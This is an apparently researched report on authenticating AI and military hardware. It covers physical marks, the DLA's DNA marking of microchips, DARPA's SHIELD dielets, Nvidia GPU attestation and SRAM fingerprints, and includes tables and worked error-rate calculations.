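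Some systems don't need a database. The maker encodes the measurement and prints it on the object beside the pattern, so an inspector can compare the two without access to the maker's records. This protects against counterfeiting only if nobody but the maker can produce a valid code. Otherwise a forger could create a new random pattern, measure it and print a matching code next to it.

A fingerprint identifies the object that carries the pattern, such as the metal case of a server. Makers can also buy labels with random marks already recorded on them for a few euro cents each, and the fingerprint then identifies the label. The label's pattern is just as hard to copy, but anyone who can remove the label intact can attach it to another object.

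### Dust Identity and the dummy servers

DUST Identity sells physical marks for hardware and used the Super Micro indictment to promote them the day after prosecutors unsealed it. The company's *The Dummy Server Problem* (2026) argues that serial-number stickers fail because they are only information attached to an object. DUST Identity says it embeds unique physical signatures in hardware during manufacture, and that these are "impossible to replicate or transfer". It claims that auditors and Commerce Department inspectors who scanned the hardware would have known immediately that it wasn't what the manufacturer had built.

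This is a vendor's claim about a case in which nobody used its product. The post gives no error rates, describes no test and does not explain what the signatures are made of.

The claim is partly reasonable. A dummy without an enrolled mark should fail a scan, provided that Super Micro had marked the real servers and the auditors had used a reader. The auditors would also have needed a database that the defendants could not edit. That would have been hard to ensure because one of the accused was a co-founder and board member, and an insider might be able to enrol a dummy as a genuine server. Switching on a few machines would also have exposed the replicas, even if no servers had been marked.

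DUST Identity goes further and says the gap that made $2.5 billion of diversion possible would not have existed. That doesn't follow, because a mark doesn't stop a genuine server from leaving the country. The real servers had allegedly gone before the August 2025 audit, so a failed audit could only have limited further losses.

### The families compared on AI hardware

The table below applies the guide to servers and chips. The layers are inferences from the product materials and sizes that EUIPO lists for each technology, and "unknown" means that the evidence above is not enough to answer the question.

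| Mark | Layer it could go on | One unit or a class | Reader | Can it move to another object? | Heat and liquid cooling | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive RFID or NFC tag | Case, box | One unit | Radio reader, or a phone for NFC | Yes, if on a removable label | Unknown | From a few euro cents; NFC a few dozen cents |
| Electronic seal | Crate, freight container | One container | Eye or electronic reader | Should not reseal once opened | Unknown | Depends on the tag |
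| Hologram | Case, box | Class | None | Yes, if on a removable label | Unknown | Varies |
| Color-shifting ink | Label, case, papers | Class | None | Yes, if on a removable label | Unknown | Can be very expensive |
| Reactive ink | Label, papers | Class, unless it includes a unique code | Eye | Yes, if on a removable label | Reacts to water-based liquids and solvents; heat unknown | Most inks are inexpensive |
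| Copy-detection pattern | Label, case, box | Class, unless it includes a unique code | Phone or scanner | Yes, if on a removable label | Unknown | Does not rise in proportion to quantity |
| Chemical tracer | Case, box; chip package unknown | Class | Special reader or laboratory | Unknown | Unknown | Marks generally cheap, readers can be expensive |
| Fingerprint of the product's own surface | Any exposed surface | One unit | Special device and database | No | Unknown | Cannot be calculated in advance |
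| Random mark on a label | Case, box | One unit | Imaging device and database | Yes, if the label is removable | Unknown | A few euro cents |
| DUST Identity's mark | Server; other layers unknown | One unit | Scanner | No, according to the vendor | Unknown | Unknown |
| Laser engraving | Chip package, board, case | Class, unless it includes a unique code | None | No | Unknown | Significant |
| Ultra-destructible label | Case, box | Class, unless it includes a unique code | Eye or barcode reader | Designed to break | Unknown | Medium to low |
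| Mechanical seal | Case, crate | One seal | Eye | Unknown | Unknown | Much lower than an electronic seal |

The heat column is the emptiest, and it may be the most important for AI hardware. A GPU heats and cools repeatedly over years of use. A heat sink or a liquid-cooled metal plate presses against the top of the package, so a mark there would be under pressure and hidden. An inspector would have to take the cooling system apart to read it, and a coating thick enough to slow the flow of heat could harm the chip. The edges of the circuit board and the outside of the case are easier places for a mark, but they are further from the silicon that export rules are about.

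Engraving seems likely to survive heat better than ink or glue, but EUIPO gives no temperature range for it. Some inks are clearly a bad fit for servers because they could change color without any tampering. Thermochromic inks change color with temperature, and in some of them the change is permanent. EUIPO's *Thermochromic Inks* notes that even rubbing with a finger can be enough, and the heat of a running server could also trigger the change. A reactive ink could change color after a leak of water-based coolant.

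No mark in the table identifies a single GPU, stays with it permanently and is backed by published evidence that it survives in a data center. *Combating the Counterfeit* concludes that no single technique is sufficient and recommends layering different ones. For a server, that could mean a fingerprint or engraving on the case to identify it, a seal to show whether it has been opened, and the chip's own electronic identity to identify the silicon.

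### Choosing and testing a mark

EUIPO's *ISO Standards* describes two ISO standards for companies that use authentication technology. ISO 22384 covers planning how to protect a product against fraud, and ISO 22383 covers choosing an authentication solution and assessing how well it works. ISO published ISO 22383 in 2020 to replace a 2012 standard and has had it under periodic review since July 2025.

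ISO's *Security and resilience* (2020) recommends that companies assess their risk before choosing a mark. A company should establish which of its products attract counterfeiters, where fakes appear, who will check the products and how human error would affect the result. It should then weigh each mark's features, including resistance to copying and tampering, against the value of the goods, the information systems required and the risks over the product's whole life. ISO also advises against any mark that affects the product's function in an uncontrolled way, which would rule out one that interfered with a GPU's cooling.

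The standard recommends assessing the mark, the reading tools, the database and the people together as one system. Its effectiveness checks cover making the marks, delivering them, applying them to the product, managing the data, and inspecting products in both normal and emergency conditions. If a roll of unused genuine labels goes missing on the way to the factory, for example, delivery has failed, and testing the labels' ink would not reveal it. The 2012 standard also separates external attacks from internal ones by staff, subcontractors or suppliers. The allegations against Super Micro's co-founder belong in the internal category, where marks that rely on the manufacturer's honesty offer the least protection.

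Two error rates summarize how well a check performs. ISO's *Performance criteria for authentication solutions used to combat counterfeiting of material goods* (2012) defines the false acceptance rate as the proportion of authentications wrongly declared true, and the false rejection rate as the proportion wrongly declared false. False acceptances let dummies through, and false rejections lead to accusations against honest owners. In a system that scores similarity, a stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

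The 2012 wording could confuse readers about which total the proportion refers to. Suppose an inspector scans 10,000 servers, 10 of which are known fakes, and the scan passes one of the fakes. That is 10 percent of the fakes but only 0.01 percent of all the servers scanned. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure, so a buyer needs to ask how many known fakes were in the test and how many passed.

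When fraud is rare, even a low rate of false rejections can mean that most flagged servers are genuine. If the same scan wrongly rejects 1 percent of the genuine servers, it raises about 100 false alarms alongside the nine correct ones. Scanning the flagged servers again helps if the errors were caused by something random, such as a badly held reader, but not if the marks are scratched, because a scratched mark will probably fail every time. Inspectors would need a second, independent check, such as the chip's electronic identity, before accusing anyone.

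For random patterns, ISO 22387 recommends introducing the system in phases. The company first confirms that the objects have features a reader can capture, then measures how well the system tells them apart, then examines how reading conditions affect the result, and finally tests reliability where people will use it. The standard also calls for throughput tests, which would show how many servers an inspector could scan in a day. It excludes measuring how well a system copes when the pattern itself has degraded, so a mark could do well in every prescribed test without anyone learning whether it would still be readable after five years on a hot server.

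An error-free mark would still not settle an export-control case. ISO warns in the 2020 standard that "counterfeiting needs to be kept separate from diversion," although it lists preventing diversion among the possible uses of authentication. Even tracing a diverted server to its first buyer, as Gigabyte did with the one in Shanghai, requires a mark that identifies the individual unit.

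## The US military's DNA marking of microchips

In August 2012, the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys spare parts and other supplies for the US military, told its suppliers to mark microchips with plant DNA. The DNA is a taggant, like the tracers sold for clothing and packaging, but a government required this one, and it went onto hundreds of thousands of chips. The requirement started a public argument about what such a mark can prove.

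### Why the agency acted

The military keeps weapons in service for decades, often longer than manufacturers keep making the chips inside them. Replacement chips may then pass through a long chain of distributors and brokers. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) gives the example of a fighter jet component that changed hands 15 times before installation.

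Many counterfeits in this trade start out as genuine chips. Scientific American described people removing chips from discarded circuit boards, refurbishing and relabelling them, and selling them as new. A recycled chip contains the right maker's silicon but has an unknown amount of wear. An official quoted in Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019) said recycled chips were "really difficult" to tell from new ones.

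According to the Defense Logistics Agency's *RFI for DNA Marking Technologies* (2012), testing can catch counterfeit chips, but it is expensive and gets harder as counterfeiters improve. A mark would instead let a buyer establish who had supplied a chip. The agency wanted a high-security mark to have physical properties that nobody could replicate, be impossible to remove and reattach, identify items uniquely at whatever level the buyer required, and come with a system for tracking marked items.

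From November 15, 2012, the requirement applied to new purchases in Federal Supply Class 5962, the military's category for electronic microcircuits. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's *DNA Authentication Marking on Items in FSC 5962* (2012), contractors had to get the marking material from Applied DNA Sciences of New York or its licensees. The rule applied only to individual chips, not to those already on circuit boards, according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014).

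### Ink, scanner and swab

A contractor could put an invisible DNA mark on the chip or mix the DNA into the ink it already used for part numbers. Each contractor used different DNA, so the mark identified the contractor, and all of its chips could carry the same mark.

Inspectors had two ways to check a mark. For the quick test, they shone ultraviolet light or an infrared laser on the chip to see whether a mark was present. This didn't reveal the DNA sequence, so a positive result meant only that something on the chip responded to light in the expected way. For the laboratory test, they swabbed the mark and sent the sample to a laboratory, which compared its DNA with a database of known marks. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Authentication Testing* (2014) sought supplies for both tests, along with monthly reports on whether marks were authentic.

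### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members accounted for 80 percent of US chip production, opposed the plan in two letters, published together as *Public Comments* (2012). Instead, it proposed buying chips from manufacturers and their authorized distributors whenever possible. By its count, about 40 percent of the counterfeits in one industry database that year were of parts still sold through those channels.

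SIA thought the quick test would be easy to fool, because a counterfeiter would only have to imitate the marking material, not the DNA. It also warned that a sophisticated counterfeiter might transfer a mark from an authentic chip or copy its DNA. Changing the DNA often would reduce that risk, but it would complicate the database and leave surplus material to dispose of securely.

DLA replied that an independent laboratory had tried extensively to defeat the mark by chemical and mechanical means and had failed. This is useful evidence that the mark is hard to transfer physically, but weaker evidence that the quick test is hard to fool, because DLA did not say which of the two tests the laboratory had tried to fool.

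SIA also doubted that the laboratory test could keep up with demand. Applied DNA had 27 employees, 17 of them in operations, while a single Joint Strike Fighter contained more than 3,500 chips. SIA expected that DLA would skip the laboratory test, or that Applied DNA would have to use outside laboratories, which would make the database harder to protect. DLA said it had authenticated every swab submitted in a trial. That suggests a low rate of false rejections, but it doesn't show how long the test took or whether it would have caught a fake.

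Another objection was that a genuine mark shows who applied it but not whether the chip works. Static electricity or poor storage can damage an authentic chip without affecting the mark. If a broker marks a chip that has been on the market for years, the DNA identifies the broker but none of the earlier owners. SIA added that brokers would first have to remove counterfeits from their stock, using detection methods that were only partly effective.

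Meraglia (2014), a vice president at Applied DNA, replied for the company in *Point/Counterpoint* that a distributor's mark was meant only to show provenance, and that only the original manufacturer could apply a mark of authenticity. Before applying a provenance mark, a distributor needed either full documents tracing the chip or a set of tests under an industry standard. DLA called marking one of several tools, alongside product testing and buying from reputable sources.

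The two sides therefore largely agreed on what a distributor's mark meant but disagreed on whether it was worth having. The mark is mainly useful in investigations. The DLA said in a statement carried by Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2014) that investigators had often struggled to identify who supplied a chip once it had been unpacked or installed in a weapon. A mark can help identify the supplier, but only after the bad chip has arrived.

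Other objections concerned production and cost. Most major manufacturers etched part numbers with lasers, so DNA ink would add a wet step to a dry process, and stray chemicals can ruin a batch of chips. Some chips sell for a fraction of a cent, and SIA called even a one-cent increase "insupportable". DLA pointed to trials that had marked about 14,000 chips at a US manufacturer and more than 350,000 at a plant abroad. Applied DNA had also tested the mark on ceramic, plastic, glass and several metals. DLA expected the extra costs to be modest and offered to reimburse suppliers for the annual license.

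Finally, SIA objected to relying on one company, because everyone's investment would be lost if anyone defeated its technology. Applied DNA's finances were also weak. In August 2012, it reported having enough money to operate until about November, the month the requirement took effect. DLA said it was satisfied that the company was stable and had contingency plans. DLA had chosen this technology "for now" and was open to others.

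In the same exchange with Meraglia, Dustin Todd of SIA also claimed that DLA had bought 90 percent of its chips from authorized sources before the rule and more than 90 percent from unauthorized ones afterward. Meraglia deferred to DLA on the figure but understood that the agency bought only from its trusted suppliers. Both could be right, because those suppliers included distributors that DLA had approved but the manufacturers had not necessarily authorized. Todd gave no purchasing data, but if the shift was real, a rule meant to keep out counterfeits had moved DLA's purchases away from manufacturer-authorized sources.

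### From the suppliers to the agency's laboratory

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) took over the marking in December 2014, saying that leaving the work to suppliers had added time and cost. After that, according to DLA's *CL20203002 DNA Markings* (2021), newly bought chips went to its test center in Columbus, Ohio, for marking before delivery to the customer.

The change explains why official accounts give different start dates. Suppliers had to mark chips from November 15, 2012, and DLA's own laboratory began marking them on December 15, 2014. Applied DNA later dated the program to 2014, and a 2026 DLA notice dates it to 2015, the laboratory's first full year.

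The change also affected what the mark could show. A manufacturer that marks its own chip can vouch for the chip's origin, but DLA's laboratory could vouch only for what it had received. The laboratory could, however, link the mark to much better records. According to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, a swab could now lead to the supplier, the part and lot numbers, the contract and the date the chip entered DLA's stock.

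*DNA marking technology improves quality through fraud prevention* (Jones, 2016) reported that more than 700,000 marked chips were in circulation by September 2016. DLA's laboratory had marked over 120,000 of them, a somewhat slower rate than the 85,000 a year it had expected. If the total includes the chips from the early trials, those chips make up about half of it.

DLA appears to have published no figures showing that marking reduced counterfeits. In its 2014 statement, DLA called the suppliers' marking "effective in deterring counterfeiters" but gave no data. In its list of frequently asked questions, it answered a question about how much difference marking would make with the results of its trials. A convincing answer would compare how many counterfeits DLA found per thousand chips before and after the rule, with the same amount of testing. Even that comparison would not isolate the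 effect of the DNA, because Congress tightened the rules on buying military electronics at about the same time.

### The supplier leaves the business

DLA issued several requests for information to find other suppliers, but in 2021 it still considered Applied DNA the only company able to do the work. That year it signed a contract worth at most $1.04 million over up to five years, and in 2024 it extended the contract by a year, according to Applied DNA Sciences' *U.S. Defense Logistics Agency Exercises 1-Year Option Period* (2024).

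Applied DNA Sciences left the tagging business in February 2025. Sales had never grown much, according to SecuringIndustry's *Applied DNA abandons DNA authentication business*, partly because the marks needed dedicated readers while rival products worked with a smartphone. The company said it was winding the business down in accordance with its customer agreements. By October 2025, it was building a reserve of cryptocurrency. SIA had warned about relying on one supplier, and that warning proved sound, though the company lasted 12 years longer than its 2012 accounts suggested.

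On April 21, 2026, the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) asked companies for new or alternative ways to trace a chip to its vendor once it is out of its packaging. The request, *Microcircuit Traceability & Counterfeit Mitigation* (2026), set a deadline of May 22 and did not commit the government to buying anything. DLA attached a draft statement of work that still had "DNA Markings" in its title, but it also invited alternatives to DNA, including other taggants. A summary on the procurement site Govly, *Advanced Microcircuit Traceability and Counterfeit Mitigation Solutions for DLA* (2026), lists the main requirements. A mark must be durable, work on various materials and not damage the chip, and the system must be able to mark up to 10,000 chips within seven days.

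### SHIELD, a chip to authenticate a chip

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds new military technology, tried putting an electronic mark inside the chip's package. Its SHIELD program, announced in 2014, was a four-year, $50 million effort, according to Scientific American. The mark was a "dielet", a separate chip measuring 100 micrometers on each side, about the width of a human hair.

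Kane, Braun and colleagues described the version from the research institute SRI International in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*. During manufacture, each dielet receives an identification number and a secret 256-bit key, and a remote server stores a copy of both. To check a chip, an inspector holds a reader close to it. The reader's radio signal powers the dielet, which sends its number to the server. The server replies with a challenge, the dielet encrypts the challenge with its key, and the server checks the answer against its own copy of the key. The exchange takes one or two seconds.

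This avoids the weakness of the DNA program's quick test, because an imitation without the key can't produce the right answer. The dielet also has unpowered sensors that record signs of tampering, such as exposure to light. According to DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*, the dielet is deliberately fragile so that nobody can remove it intact from the package.

SRI embedded a dielet in the package of a commercial programmable chip. In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, the program's manager said that the team had demonstrated a proof of concept, that each dielet cost less than a penny, and that DARPA was looking for partners to put it into use. He said a large defense contractor and some semiconductor companies were interested. DARPA now lists the program as complete and names no manufacturer that adopted the dielet. One obstacle may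 have been the supply model that Bernstein and colleagues proposed, in which manufacturers would send finished chips to a separate facility to have dielets installed. DARPA's next program, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon, aimed to build defenses into the chip's design.

### What carries over to AI accelerators

DLA was dealing with old parts from many sellers. Only a few companies design AI accelerators, and they sell most of them directly or through server makers, so a buyer can usually ask the manufacturer whether a unit is genuine. A mark that identifies the source is also less useful with so few sources. Knowing that a diverted GPU came from Nvidia barely helps an investigator, who needs to know which customer bought it.

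The cost objections to DNA marking mostly don't apply to AI chips. The chips that Malaysian customs seized were worth about $400,000 per server, so even an expensive mark would add little to the price. Volume would be a bigger challenge, since Nvidia's estimated H100 shipments in 2024 were about 18 to 24 times the number of chips that DLA planned to mark each year. The military had little leverage over manufacturers, who could decline to sell to it because, as SIA noted, it bought less than 1 percent of the world's semiconductors. Governments have more leverage over AI chips because they can make a mark a condition of export, although the industry's opposition to the Chip Security Act in 2026 suggests that manufacturers would resist that too.

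Other lessons do apply to AI chips. Data-center GPUs usually reach the customer already installed on boards, so a rule for AI chips would have to cover chips on boards, which DLA exempted. The mark should be applied at the factory, since one added later gives no evidence of what happened to the chip before. Officials would need to keep their own copy of the reference database, and the means to read the marks, in case the supplier closes. They would also need to count counterfeits and diverted units before the rule takes effect, or they will be no better able than DLA to show that it worked.

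SHIELD's most relevant feature for AI hardware is that an inspector can read the dielet without switching on the host chip. That would have been useful for inspecting the boxed servers in the Super Micro warehouses, but the reading device has to be very close to the chip, so the inspector would still have had to open each case and perhaps remove the cooling system.

The two markets may also become more alike. As data centers replace their GPUs, brokers will probably handle more of the used ones, and buyers will then have trouble telling worn chips from new ones, as DLA originally did.

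## Reading a chip's built-in identity

SHIELD identified a chip using a second chip inside the same package. Recent AI accelerators don't need a second chip because the manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor itself. Software can request proof that a running GPU has this key, along with a report on its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. Researchers have also developed circuits that produce a fingerprint from random manufacturing variation, but Nvidia's published process relies on a stored key.

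### Why a reported serial number proves little

A server can display the serial numbers of its GPUs on request. Each number passes through several layers of software before an inspector sees it, including the driver, which lets the operating system control the GPU. The server's owner controls most of these layers and could change one to show a different number, so a displayed serial number is little more reliable than one on the owner's sticker.

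The number isn't secret either. It may appear on labels, invoices and loan documents, and anyone who has seen it can repeat it. Encrypting it wouldn't solve the problem, because someone could record the encrypted message and send it again. Convincing evidence has to be something only the right chip could produce and nobody could have recorded in advance.

### A private key, a certificate and a fresh number

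Public-key cryptography can provide this evidence. It uses a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The private key produces a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but the public key cannot be used to sign anything. An export officer could therefore check a chip without holding any secrets, whereas in SHIELD a server had to hold a copy of every dielet's secret key.

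A public key doesn't show who made the chip, because anyone can generate a key pair. The manufacturer therefore issues a certificate, a short file that contains the chip's public key and carries the manufacturer's signature. Manufacturers usually issue certificates in a chain, where a root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the next certificate, and so on down to the chip's own. The verifier, meaning the person or program doing the check, needs to know only the root's public key beforehand.

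The check then has four steps:

1. The verifier generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the nonce, together with any other information it is reporting.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the public key in the chip's certificate.
4. The verifier follows the chain of certificates to the root and asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them.

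The nonce prevents a recorded answer from being reused, because the old signature covers an old number. On the network switches in Nvidia's GB200 racks, the nonce is 256 bits long, so it is extremely unlikely to repeat. According to Nvidia, an operator can leave the nonce out of one of the commands, and the switch's management controller will then generate it. That may suit routine maintenance, but an inspector should always supply the nonce, because an owner whose equipment chooses it could have recorded the answer in advance.

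Many of Nvidia's components follow an industry standard for this exchange, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). Nvidia (2025) lists several commands, including ones to get the certificates, send a challenge and get the firmware measurements.

### Nvidia's process on the H100

Nvidia developed its GPU check for confidential computing, a feature that protects a cloud customer's data from the company running the cloud. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a protected part of the server that the cloud company's software cannot read. Before this program sends data to a GPU, it requests an attestation as evidence that the GPU is genuine and in a safe state. An attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity and the firmware it is running.

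*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of how this works. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, intercepted communications between the software and the GPU on a server with eight H100s. Much of the system is proprietary, so they filled gaps using Nvidia's patents and open-source code. Some details are still unclear, such as which of the GPU's security processors performs attestation. Nvidia named one in its patents, and its engineers named another in a talk.

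At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses on the chip and issues a certificate for it. The key cannot be changed afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can use it.

Each time the GPU starts, it creates a second key, the attestation key, for signing reports. Permanent boot code loads the first piece of firmware, and the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of that firmware to produce the key. Each measurement is a hash, a short value calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so different firmware leads to a different attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which links the reports to the chip. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on a system for running confidential AI programs, briefly describes the same sequence.

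The verifier next collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for the attestation key and the device identity, and the driver supplies the other three, up to Nvidia's root. The verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks each signature and contacts Nvidia's online revocation service.

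If the chain is valid, the verifier requests the report, which contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware on the graphics board. The verifier uses these version numbers to download files of reference values, often called golden measurements, which Nvidia has also signed. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows that Nvidia publishes a separate file for each product and firmware release. If any measurement in the report differs from the permitted values, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

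Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier reports at the end. The results most useful to an inspector are below.

| Result | What it tells an inspector |
|---|---|
| Nonce match | The report answers this request and is not an old recording |
| Report signature verified | The attestation key signed the report, and nobody has changed it since |
| Certificate status | Whether the certificate is valid, expired, invalid or revoked |
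| Firmware identifier match | The certificate and the report refer to the same firmware |
| Measurement result | The measurements match Nvidia's reference values |
| Hardware model and unique identifier | Which model answered, and which individual unit |
| Secure boot and debug status | Whether secure boot and the debugging facilities are on |

The unique identifier is an electronic serial number backed by a signature. It can link a GPU to its entry in a chip registry if someone recorded the identifier at enrolment.

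In a sample result from Intel (2026) for two Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs' own certificates expire on the last day of the year 9999, while the certificates for the reference values expire in 2027. Because the GPU certificates effectively never expire, they stay valid until Nvidia revokes them, and a verifier that skips the revocation check might accept a key that Nvidia revoked years ago.

A failed attestation does not by itself stop anyone from using the GPU for ordinary work, and whoever runs the check decides how to respond. Nvidia says that in confidential-computing mode, the user or the data center's control software must mark the GPU as ready after seeing the result. This step isn't required outside that mode.

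This suits a cloud customer, who wants an accurate result, but the owner of hardware under inspection may want the check to pass even when it should fail. Nvidia offers a verifier that runs on the customer's own machine and a remote one that returns a signed result. An owner could alter a local verifier to display a pass, so an inspector should either analyze the GPU's signed report on a separate computer or insist on a signed result that contains the inspector's own nonce.

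### Which products support attestation

Nvidia's revocation service has covered the H100 since July 2023 and NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs within a system, since August 2024, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. The process for attesting a single GPU is the same on the newer Blackwell generation, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, a list for one of its confidential-computing products, includes the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000, and another version of the list adds the B300. Intel's verification service can check up to eight GPUs in one request, enough for a typical eight-GPU server.

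Nvidia also supports attestation on several networking products, including its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network adapters. This helps with the problem of layers, since a verifier can also check the identity of parts around a GPU. In a GB200 switch tray, for instance, separate keys cover the management controller, the switch chips and the firmware of the tray's processor. The management controller collects most of the attestation responses and passes them to the verifier.

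A genuine GPU and a genuine switch chip could each produce a valid signature while sitting in different trays, so valid signatures don't show that the parts belong together. Nvidia's GPU results can include identifiers for the connections between GPUs and switch chips, which would give an inspector some evidence of how the parts are wired.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's confidential-computing check requires data-center hardware and doesn't help a customer renting a consumer Blackwell card. Many operators also leave confidential computing off because most work doesn't need it. Nvidia's current toolkit offers a more general attestation that works without confidential computing on "a supported NVIDIA GPU", which could make inspections less disruptive.

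### Who has to be trusted

A verifier has to trust Nvidia at almost every step. Nvidia makes the GPU, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. Nvidia (2025) says that the separate security chips on its boards do not support attestation certificates from anyone else.

The verifier also has to trust the factories. For one of the keys in the switch tray, Nvidia (2026) describes a root authority, an intermediate authority at its headquarters, and further authorities for the manufacturing facilities, which certify the devices directly. A dishonest employee with access to a facility's signing key could in principle certify a key that belongs to no real device, and the verifier would still see a valid certificate chain.

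Another company's verifier may be only partly independent of Nvidia. Intel's service normally forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia for checking. It can use a local verifier instead, but that still gets its reference values and revocation data from Nvidia. This is reasonable for a buyer who only wants to know whether Nvidia made the GPU, but less satisfactory for anyone who distrusts Nvidia's records.

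A cloud customer must also trust the server's central processor, since Intel says a GPU alone is not a complete system for confidential computing. Gu and colleagues cite research that found many flaws in the protections on both Intel and AMD processors, and these flaws need prompt updates. The processor matters less to an inspector who only wants to identify a GPU, because the GPU signs its own report.

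Attackers can physically extract keys from permanent memory, according to *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026). The paper is about small connected devices in general, but a machine holding a copied GPU key could pass as that GPU. Nvidia's design treats sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package, as out of scope. Gu and colleagues explain that modern packaging makes these attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

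Nvidia's remote service also raises privacy concerns. Its *Introduction* says that the company collects users' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs, and deletes the data when it no longer needs them. An owner with confidential facilities may therefore prefer a local check.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variation serves as a fingerprint that is hard to copy. The random patterns sold for labels are optical PUFs. In a chip, the most common source of this variation is static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory that processors use for data they need immediately.

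Each SRAM cell stores a 0 or a 1 in a small circuit with two stable states. When the power comes on, the cell settles into one of them before any software writes to it. Tiny differences between transistors make most cells usually start with the same value, and the pattern of these values differs from chip to chip. Some cells are almost perfectly balanced, so their starting value varies.

During enrolment, the manufacturer switches the chip on several times, notes which cells are stable and records their values. Later readings vary slightly, as they do with the random patterns on labels. The simplest check is therefore to count the bits that differ from the record (the Hamming distance) and accept the chip if the count is below a threshold.

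The chip can also turn its fingerprint into a secret key, which works like the fused one but doesn't have to be stored while the power is off. This needs error correction, because a single wrong bit in the fingerprint reading produces a completely different key. At enrolment, the manufacturer calculates helper data that the chip later uses to correct its reading.

In a toy version, suppose three cells start up as 1, 0, 1. The helper data record only that the second cell differs from the first and the third matches it. If a later reading comes out as 1, 1, 1, the first and third cells imply that the first value is 1, while the second implies 0. Taking the majority value gives 1, and the helper data then restore the original 1, 0, 1. Someone who sees only the helper data can't tell whether the pattern is 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0, but can rule out the other six possibilities. Error correction always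 reveals some information in this way, so designers start with many more bits than the key needs. A method called a fuzzy extractor combines error correction with a final hash, which condenses the repaired reading into a uniform, unpredictable key.

In *DUFT*, Imam, Zafar and Munir (2026) use SRAM fingerprints in a challenge-and-response system for small devices. A server stores a set of challenges and their correct responses, for example 10,000 pairs per device, and uses each pair only once. Unlike a list of public keys, this database must be kept secret, because a thief who copied it would have the correct responses.

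### A worked example with 256 bits

Suppose a fingerprint has 256 bits, each independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The fingerprints of two different chips will differ in 256 × 0.5 = 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8 bits.

If an inspector reads the same chip twice and each of the 256 bits has a 5 percent chance of changing between readings, the expected number of differences is 256 × 0.05, or about 13. The standard deviation is √(256 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.5.

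A threshold of 64 separates these two cases widely. It is 8 standard deviations below the average for different chips and more than 14 above the average for the same chip. The exact chance that two unrelated chips differ in 64 bits or fewer is

P = Σ C(256, k) / 2²⁵⁶, for k from 0 to 64,

which comes to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in 4 quadrillion. The chance of wrongly rejecting the genuine chip is smaller still. Even if an inspector compared a reading with a registry of 2 million unrelated chips, the chance of a false match would be about one in 2 billion.

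### How real chips compare

On real chips, Imam and colleagues measured differences of 2.5 to 3.7 percent between readings of the same chip, which is better than in the example. But different chips differed in only about 41 to 42 percent of their bits instead of 50 percent. This can happen when, for example, cells of a certain design start as 1 more often than 0.

Those few percentage points make false matches much more likely. At 41 percent, two chips would differ in about 105 of 256 bits on average. The chance of a false match at a threshold of 64 rises to about one in 17 million, and a search of 2 million records would have about an 11 percent chance of producing at least one. Lowering the threshold to 40 would restore the margin and still accept a chip with 3.7 percent noise, whose readings differ in only nine or ten bits. But it would leave less room for a chip that has become noisier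 with heat or age.

These figures still assume that the bits are independent, but Imam and colleagues found that they are not entirely so. Their most cautious measure, min-entropy, estimates how hard the fingerprint is for a well-informed attacker to guess. After allowing for what the helper data reveal, every 54 stable bits had only about 18.5 to 19.7 bits of min-entropy. At that rate, 256 stable bits would be about as hard to guess as 90 coin tosses, which still leaves a huge number of possibilities.

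Screening out unstable cells can greatly reduce noise. *A Proof of Concept SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) Key Generation Mechanism* (2019) reports tests on commercial memory chips with initial error rates of 3 to 5 percent. Removing the cells that changed over four power cycles cut the rate to about 1 percent, and screening over 25 cycles cut it to below 0.1 percent. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a 256-bit reading would still have about a 23 percent chance of containing at least one error, so a key would need error correction, though a simple comparison against a threshold would not.

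Two experiments used GPUs. In *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015), Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen read the memory of 17 devices from an older Nvidia model, the GTX 295. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026), a survey of fingerprints that software can read, includes G-PUF, which runs a GPU faster than its rated speed (overclocking) and uses the resulting errors in matrix multiplication as the fingerprint.

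| Test | Hardware | Same chip, read again | Different chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | None | 5% | 50% |
| Imam and colleagues | Memory chips and microcontrollers | 2.5–3.7% | About 41–42% |
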